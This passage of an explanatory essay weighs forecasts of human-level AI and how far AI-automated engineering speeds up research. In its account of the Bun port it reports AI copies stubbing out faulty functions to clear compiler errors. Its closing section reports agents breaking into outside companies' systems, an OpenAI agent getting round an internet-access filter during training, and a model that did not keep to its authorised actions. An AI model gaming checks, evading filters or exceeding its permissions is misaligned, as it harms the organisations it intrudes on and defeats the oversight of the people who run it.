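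In Cotra's model, a new method that cut the computation required a thousandfold would bring the date forward by about twelve years. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can predict when such a discovery will come, and that using an average rate of improvement hides this. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he found the anchors more useful for setting rough bounds on the date than for predicting it. He thought that if computation on the scale of the larger anchors becomes affordable this century, it would be surprising if AI took much longer.

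Later evidence partly supports both sides. Epoch AI estimated in late 2022 that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition was halving about every nine months, at least two and a half times as fast as Cotra had assumed. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that a forecast based on 2020 methods would soon be outdated. But the leading developers have kept increasing their training compute and have not found a method that needs far less, which he thought possible. Cotra was right that the leading systems of the next few years would depend on how much computation people could afford.

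### The same models with different inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and 89 experts, not all of them in AI. Several of the tournament's forecasts could replace inputs to Cotra's model, so Hadshar and the institute reran it with the superforecasters' medians.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
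|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050, later 2040 | About 2090 |

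The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, though their forecast for algorithms covered only image recognition. Their date was decades later mainly because of their figures for prices and spending, which imply that affordable computation grows tenfold every nine years instead of every four. Slower growth in spending made the largest difference.

The starting values in the table also imply training runs of very different sizes. Cotra's would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 2025, and the superforecasters' about 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. That is about twenty times the superforecasters' figure and about an eighth of Cotra's.

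The institute made the same comparison with Epoch's Direct Approach, a 2023 model that estimates the training requirement from language models. As developers train a language model with more computation, its text becomes harder to distinguish from human text, so a judge has to read more of it to tell the difference. Epoch estimated how much computation would make a model's writing indistinguishable from a human's over the length of, for example, a scientific paper. A system that can do this should also be able to do the intellectual work of writing such a paper.

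Hadshar kept Epoch's requirement and changed the inputs for money and algorithms. Transformative AI here means AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, which is a stricter standard than human-level AI.

| | Epoch | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold |
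| Cost of the largest run | $60 million in 2023 | $60 million in 2024 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Median date | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |

Spending growth again mattered most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. At 11% a year, spending grows less than threefold in a decade, while at 91% it grows more than 600-fold.

The forecasters had reasons for expecting slow growth. One team noted that the cost of the largest training runs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed to "serious belt-tightening" at Meta and Google, and a third suggested that recent spending might have been "just researchers showing off". The second team was briefly right, since capital spending by the largest data-centre companies fell slightly in 2023. But it had also pointed to rich competitors with strong reasons to build AI products, which turned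 out to matter much more.

### How the inputs compare with what happened

The mid-range estimate of $430 million for training GPT-4.5 allows a rough check on the spending forecasts. If the largest run cost $60 million two years earlier, spending grew by about 170% a year, faster than the top of Epoch's range. Under Epoch's lowest-cost assumptions, training GPT-4.5 cost about $130 million, which still means growth of 47% a year, more than twice the experts' highest figure.

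Epoch was also closer on algorithms. Estimates suggest that the efficiency of training algorithms triples each year, which is well inside Epoch's range and outside the other two, though efficiency may improve more slowly in small models.

These results make 2036 a better guide than 2052 or 2065 if the rest of the Direct Approach is sound, but they don't test its estimate of how much computation is enough. They also cover only the first few years. Spending on the largest runs can't keep growing by 170% a year, because within about 15 years a single run would cost more than the world economy produces in a year. A forecaster who updates the early growth rates also has to decide when that growth will end.

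The forecasters' own estimates were much lower than the models implied. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median answer was 3.75%. With the experts' inputs it gave 65%, but their own median was 16%. They may have thought that computation would not be enough without further discoveries, or that even human-level AI would not make the economy grow fast enough to count as transformative. The superforecasters gave AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change, a 13% chance by 2070. That is also far below 53%, so doubts about economic growth explain only part of the gap.

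The superforecasters' answers also depended on the wording. When asked whether AGI would arrive by the end of 2072, about 38% agreed, but only 26% had given it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. Their poor recent record in Todd's comparison is another reason to treat their forecasts with caution. The leaders of AI companies were mostly only a little too optimistic, and their six-month predictions would have been fairly accurate if stretched to between six and 18 months.

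### Counting discoveries

Models that count discoveries instead of computation give much later dates. One type uses how long researchers have tried to build AGI without success to estimate the chance of success with each further year or unit of effort. Another estimates how many insights are still missing and how quickly researchers find them. In a comparison cited by Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2052 for the computation-based biological anchors model, after 2100 for a model based on past attempts, and after 3000 for one based on insights.

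The date after 3000 is hard to take seriously as a prediction, but it shows what can happen when design is the only limit in a model. Nobody knows all the missing insights or how much research remains. If a forecaster guesses that researchers have found only a small share of the insights and will find the rest at the old pace, the wait is very long. Faster computers shorten it only if the model includes their effect on how quickly researchers find insights.

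### Multiplying the necessary steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) combines engineering, hardware and politics in one calculation. The paper was an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all economically or strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that the systems must already be in use on a large scale. They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

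| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
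| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The top two rows cover software and have a combined chance of 24%. The next three, on running costs, robots and production, have a combined chance of only 4.4%, and the political and economic rows have 38%. If the software were certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%, whereas if running costs, robots and production were certain, it would rise to 9%. Hardware is therefore a tighter limit than engineering in this forecast.

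Much of this comes from their estimate of the brain's computing power, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. That is at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ that Byrnes took from Cotra. They also expected hardware to become at most about 100 times as efficient within 15 years. With Cotra's figure, running an AI would probably be cheap and the world would need far fewer new chip factories. If those two steps each had a 95% chance instead of 16% and 46%, the overall probability would be about 5%.

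Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast transformative AGI, which they stressed is a much higher bar than expensive superhuman AI. A system that can do the full range of human intellectual work doesn't need robots, and the first one could be expensive and rare. It needs only the algorithms and perhaps fast learning. Their estimates give a 60% chance of such a system by 2043, or 24% if fast learning is necessary.

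The usual objection to such a calculation is that the steps are correlated. If researchers find the algorithms, investors will pay for more chip factories, and AI will help to design better chips and robots. Correlation can greatly raise the chance that every step succeeds. Ten independent steps, each with a 58% chance, all succeed about 0.4% of the time. If instead conditions are equally likely to be favourable to AI, with a 90% chance for each step, or unfavourable, with a 26% chance for each, the average for a single step is still 58%, but all ten succeed about 17% of the time.

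Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes the earlier steps succeeded, and they said theirs did. They assumed, for example, that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today. They also thought early success would make some later steps harder, because governments would be more likely to regulate AI and rival countries more likely to go to war over it.

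Such adjustments are still hard to make large enough. In the example, a step has a 58% chance if nothing is known about the others, 76% after one success, 85% after two and nearly 90% after three, because each success is evidence that the world is favourable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the third step in their list only a 16% chance. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because they based it on physical limits to chips as well as on their high estimate for the brain. But a reader who accepts Cotra's estimate for the brain has good reason to reject their total.

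### What researchers think mattered

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives AI researchers' median answers to a question about scarcer inputs, meant to gauge how much each input contributed. Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023.

| Change to the past | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Computing became 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
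| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the researcher effort | 25% |

The losses add up to well over 100%, so they can't be separate shares of the credit. The inputs overlap.

The changes also differ in size. Respondents imagined half as many researchers, but computing that ended up four times as expensive as it really was. If a fourfold price increase reduces progress by 60%, and each doubling reduces it by the same proportion, one doubling reduces it by about 37%. Hardware still has a larger effect than researcher effort, which has a 25% effect, but the gap is smaller than the 60% figure suggests. Funding has almost the same effect as hardware, so these researchers gave money more weight than most participants in the AGI-09 survey did.

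The same answers can give rough weights for the Cobb-Douglas function. Computing gets about 0.6 of the combined weight of researchers and machines, close to the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill estimated from AI companies' spending. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation treats the medians as more exact than they are. It also ignores that the shortage of researchers would have lasted the whole period, while the effect of expensive computing would have grown gradually.

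By 2023 algorithmic progress had fallen from joint second place to joint last with researcher effort. People may not have changed their minds, because the answers varied widely and many people may have misread the question. Grace and colleagues thought the fairly even answers were evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress.

Each survey date in the table is the year by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance, and doesn't come from adding up such inputs. The last row's figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth edition. AI Impacts carried out that edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

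| Survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI doing every task moved 13 years closer, but the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year closer on average. If participants had built their forecasts from a list of remaining work, the dates should have moved by more similar amounts. The forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023, participants asked to name a year for a given probability expected a 50% chance after 17 years, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

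The 2023 survey counted a specific task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could take less than a year to build a system that does it. Each date is therefore an estimate of when the necessary ideas and hardware will exist and at most a year of engineering will remain. Participants expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Three years after the survey, language models were already contributing to original mathematics, so at least some of these dates look much too late.

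The choice of participants can make the forecast dates earlier or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. According to Portfolio, though, staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the December 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants. These staff know the most about how long it takes to engineer the newest models.

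### Extending the trend in what AI can do

A forecaster can also ignore the inputs and extend a trend in what AI systems achieve. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the programming tasks that a model can complete. This "time horizon" has doubled at roughly regular intervals. The trend includes the effects of more money, better chips and more engineering, so the forecaster doesn't have to separate them. But it is a poor guide if one of those inputs is about to grow faster or slower than before.

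Suppose a model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and that fully automating programming requires it to do tasks that take 2,000 hours, about a year of work. The length of task it can do has to double seven times. This takes 28 months at four months per doubling, and just over four years at seven months. If the required tasks were ten times longer, the faster trend would take only 13 more months. On a steady exponential trend, the date therefore changes fairly little even when people disagree widely about how much work a system must be able to do.

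Small changes in the trend itself matter more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. If each takes 10% longer, they take 38 months.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model also accounts for how less capable AI systems can speed up the research that improves them. The December 2025 version predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from these systems. Changing one engineering assumption can therefore move the forecast date by years, even when hardware and money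 stay the same.

In 2026 the group added evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers' work and on AI companies' revenue. Both help with a weakness of the time horizon, whose test tasks are tidier than real jobs. A measured speed-up shows whether AI helps with a company's own work, though faster coding speeds up research only if coding was holding it back. Revenue shows what customers will pay for, but it also depends on prices, sales staff and how many chips a company has to serve its customers.

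By late 2026 the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed the work down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were overreacting to a new METR report, since AI companies had been describing the same pace of development for months.

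In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander also relies on the time-horizon trend but gives a much wider range. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of reaching it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. AI that speeds up its own development could bring the date forward. A worldwide shortage of computing power, which he expects in about 2028, could delay it if algorithmic progress depends on computing more than he thinks. He thinks nobody knows how quickly research would advance if there were far more AI talent than computing power to support it.

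## What changes when AI does the engineering

Most forecasters who expect human-level AI within a few years assume that AI systems will do much of the remaining engineering. This has partly happened at the leading laboratories. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its programs in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. If writing code had been the main limit on Anthropic's pace, the company should since have become several times faster, but in September 2026 it reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace.

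### Amdahl's law

Both of Anthropic's figures can be right, because writing code is only part of a researcher's work. Suppose a researcher takes ten days to test an idea. She spends three days writing the code, four waiting for the experiment, two interpreting the result and choosing the next idea, and one checking that the code did what she intended. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 0.3 days and the whole cycle takes 7.3, which makes her 1.37 times faster. If the coding took no time at all, the cycle would still take seven days, and she would be only 1.43 times faster.

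This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors does little to speed up a program if much of it has to run in sequence. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | If it takes no time |
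|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but it may grow or shrink. Faster coding can create more work later, since somebody has to check the extra code. If different people write and check the code, the team can't finish more than the checkers get through. But faster coding can also replace other kinds of work. A researcher who can have a hundred automatic tests written in a minute may need much less than a day for checking. A team may also take on jobs that it would never have attempted by hand.

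### The Bun port

One such job was translating the JavaScript tool Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, did this in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the model's success.

Bun had many crashes and memory leaks, often because a programmer had forgotten to release memory or had released it twice. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought three engineers who knew the program well would need about a year to translate it. They could have fixed nothing else in that time, so he had planned to leave Bun in Zig.

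He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and had it write the answers into a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

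Even so, the copies ran into something like Brooks's coordination problem. Within two minutes they were undoing one another's work in a shared folder, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this. When the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, some copies removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so he changed the instructions again. He spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems and correcting the process that produced the code, rather than the code itself.

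Bun's existing tests then showed what still failed. They make more than a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code into the main program once every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

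If his estimate of a year is right, the translation was about 33 times faster than it would have been by hand. Nobody did it by hand, so we can't check this. The COCOMO formula gives about 560 person-years for writing a program of this size from scratch, compared with Sumner's estimate of three for translating it. The formula is unreliable, but the difference is so large mainly because a translator doesn't have to design anything. The Zig program was already a complete design, and the tests could show whether the copy worked, but developers of a new kind of AI have no such design or tests.

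The checks after the merge also took longer than the translation. Claude Code began to use the Rust version in mid-June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside it. But when Sumner published his account on 8 July, 55 days after the merge, the new Bun was available to the public only as a test version. By then his team had completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults introduced by the translation. If a translation by hand would have needed the same 55 days of checks, the whole job took 66 days instead of 420. It was then about six times faster, compared with 33 times for the translation alone, and the speedup was smaller still if the checks continued after 8 July.

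Amdahl's law leaves out part of the benefit, because the realistic alternative was no translation. The new version fixed 128 known bugs and ran several common jobs 2–5% faster. If engineering were cheap, a laboratory could use the same method to rewrite its training software, a job its engineers may never have had time for. Its chips would then spend less time idle, so it would need less hardware for the same work.

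### What software companies gained

Few engineering jobs come with a finished design and a million ready-made checks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines more ordinary work at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output per engineer within twelve months. He measured output in pull requests, sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to check before they are added to the program. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

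The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average in early 2025. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they adopted AI tools with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive, measured by pull requests. Two stricter methods gave only 1.14 and 1.18, and neither was statistically firm, though they think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising for months.

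The gain was about 44% in parts of the code created since 2022, but only 12% in older parts, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The difference matters for AI laboratories because they have both old infrastructure and new experimental code. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it put no limit on what developers could spend on AI. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and AI fees per pull request rose more than tenfold.

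The extra code doubled the number of pull requests each reviewer had to check, because pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company responded partly with more human review but mostly by having AI tools review the code, so people checked a smaller share of the changes.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
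| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers did not revert a larger share of their changes afterwards, so quality did not drop suddenly. But problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody understands, would not show up in that measure.

Open-source AI projects show a similar tendency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. Among the most automated accounts, which the paper calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell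 from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Turning code into a finished product takes other steps besides review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from ones that complete lines of code automatically to agents that work alone on a whole task. The table gives their combined effect.

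| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If the two had equal weight, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. They also found more new apps overall in four app stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months.

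A factor of 1.3 is probably too pessimistic for an AI laboratory. The study didn't cover software that companies use only internally, and most of a laboratory's research code never becomes a product and only has to run one experiment correctly. Researchers can skip much of the packaging and publishing that delays an app, though they still have to check the code and understand the result.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to speed than the number of lines. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,097 developers, estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions (small units of code) in American Python programs, but that this raised developers' output by only 3.6%. Anthropic's 80% could therefore mean a large or a small gain in speed.

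Controlled experiments would give better evidence, but they have become harder to run. In early 2025 METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) tried again with newer tools and concluded that its new result was unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who gain most from it were presumably the most likely to refuse. Others ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long each task had taken. METR thought that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but couldn't give a reliable figure.

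### All of the engineering and none of the answers

All these studies measure software work, but the date of human-level AI depends more on whether AI can do research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so AI agents could not look up the answers. The agents received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers, and so knew the problems better than any ordinary reviewer, then graded the results.

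The agents did all the engineering themselves but made no substantial progress on either question. If engineering time had been the main obstacle to these two papers, the agents should have produced at least a rough version of the findings.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often AI agents would fail. Six days is also short compared with the months researchers usually spend on a paper, though agents work much faster than people. The test still separates writing code from making research decisions, which is hard to do inside a company. AI can write nearly all the code there while people still make most of the decisions that determine whether it was worth writing, such as which question to study, whether an approach has stopped working and what a result means.

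### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic has tried to measure automation across all its research instead of counting code. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic's staff divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

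Given Amdahl's law, it is unsurprising that Anthropic's pace did not double. If Claude had done its 26% of the work in no time and everything else had taken as long as before, Anthropic would have been only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work in no time. Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, which could add to the gain, but supervising it takes time.

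The 26% is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and published neither the list of tasks nor the rating for each one. Tasks are also weighted by the time people spend on them, so a task that AI makes very quick would get almost no weight in a new survey of staff time. Successful automation could therefore lower the measured share of automated work.

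In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still direct the system and set research priorities. People had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. An agent that needs help once in an eight-hour task may still save most of the day, but someone who understands the task well enough to help has to be available.

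Neither company's figure measures how much sooner the next model will be ready. Measuring this would require an estimate of how long the same model would have taken without AI, and no laboratory is likely to stop using its own tools to get that estimate.

### When AI speeds up the research that improves AI

A modest speed-up today could still lead to a large one if each better model helps to build the next. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

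The researchers then asked the participants to suppose that AI could beat people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' hardly moved. Supposing that AI was skilled at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected this by 2027. With so few participants, a few different answers could have changed these medians substantially, and some answers to the survey differed by several orders of magnitude.

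The low figures make sense because both groups thought it unlikely that the supply of computing would grow much faster, so better software would have to provide nearly all of the acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that each year computing for the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold and algorithms become about three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 13.5-fold. Three years of that growth in a single year would multiply effective compute by about 2,460. If computing still grew only 4.5-fold, algorithms would have to become about 550 times as efficient that year instead of three times, which is equivalent to nearly six years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

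In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in late October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI asks whether AI could keep up such an acceleration with a fixed number of chips and researchers. He distinguishes more capable AI, which can do a larger share of research tasks, from more efficient AI, which can do more of the same tasks on the same chips. Most earlier models treat all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that if this were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

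In his model, tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is *σ*, research effort can't grow by more than a factor of

[1/(1 − *α*)]^(1/(1 − *σ*)),

even with unlimited AI labour. When *σ* is 0, this is the limit from Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from an economic model by Epoch AI.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Maximum if *σ* is 0 | Maximum if *σ* is 0.61 |
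|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |

Research effort can't reach the higher maximum unless AI also takes little computing power to run. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run enough AI to match the output of its human staff. Research effort can then at most double, however many tasks the AI can do. A laboratory with a more capable model would spread the same chips over more tasks without adding any labour. The computing power needed to run Claude may therefore have kept Anthropic from seeing a doubling, along with the tasks that Claude couldn't do.

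For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research has to at least double both the maximum in the table and the AI labour the chips can supply. From past trends, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research raises the maximum about 11-fold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required doubling. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker condition in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability that progress will keep accelerating, because the data are too poor to estimate one. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

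Cunningham and colleagues' September 2026 figures are also close to the threshold, because efficiency and research effort had grown at about the same rate. A loop in which AI supplied all the extra research effort would just about sustain itself.

Accounting for the computing power used in experiments could push the result well below the threshold. Tadepalli compares gains in efficiency only with growth in research staff, although laboratories were also running far more experiments. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the gains, as the companies' spending suggests, doubling labour alone would make AI only about 1.3 times as efficient instead of 2.1 times, and progress would slow down. But progress could also be faster than his model predicts, because it treats an AI with better judgement than the best human researchers as just a cheaper worker.

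### The steps that remain slow

Even if the coding took no time, the researcher with the ten-day cycle would still need seven days, including four spent waiting for the experiment. AI can prepare more experiments at once or stop a failing one early, but writing the program for a two-month training run in an afternoon doesn't shorten the run itself. Shortening the run requires more chips, or software that makes better use of them.

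Better judgement about what to try reduces the number of cycles needed. Suppose one idea in ten works, so that the researcher needs on average ten cycles, or 100 days, to find one. If she became twice as likely to pick one that works, she would need 50 days on average, even though each step took as long as before. Amdahl's law does not limit this gain as long as every cycle depends on choosing well. The agents seemed to lack this judgement in the test with the NeurIPS papers. If AI acquires it, this could affect the date of human-level AI much more than automatic coding would.

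Checking is easy to automate when tests already define success, as they did for Bun. A new training method usually has no such tests. When a score improves, a researcher has to find out whether the method works, the code contains a mistake or the model has found a way to cheat, and that may take another experiment. A laboratory that hands the checking to AI reviewers, as the company in He and colleagues' study largely did, will move faster but risks building several months of work on a wrong result.

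Physical construction speeds up least. An AI system may design a data centre or fill in a permit application in minutes, but the developer still has to wait for the transformer and the power line. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. It also predicts that institutions will lag behind. The American drug regulator, for instance, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, and it held its meeting on the Pfizer covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Licensing large training runs in the same way would add similar delays, which faster engineering could not shorten.

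### The pauses of August and September 2026

A company can also stop work it considers unsafe. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the later training of its newest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

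A longer interruption followed in September. During a training run on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

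None of the usual three inputs was a binding limit on these runs. OpenAI had the chips, money and engineers, and more of them would have helped only if they had produced the missing safeguards sooner. The August pause was short, and researchers could use the time to design experiments or analyse old ones, so it may have delayed progress by less than two weeks. Rivals could also keep working. A pause by one company delays human-level AI only if that company would have got there first, or if others were relying on its results.

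Pausing a suspect model slows a laboratory more as AI does more of the engineering. When people wrote all the code, a laboratory could stop using a model and keep its engineering capacity. If its newest model writes most of its code and leads a quarter of its research, pausing that model removes much of this capacity, including some of what the laboratory needs to build the safeguards. It can go back to an older model it trusts, but it will work at that model's speed until the problem is solved.
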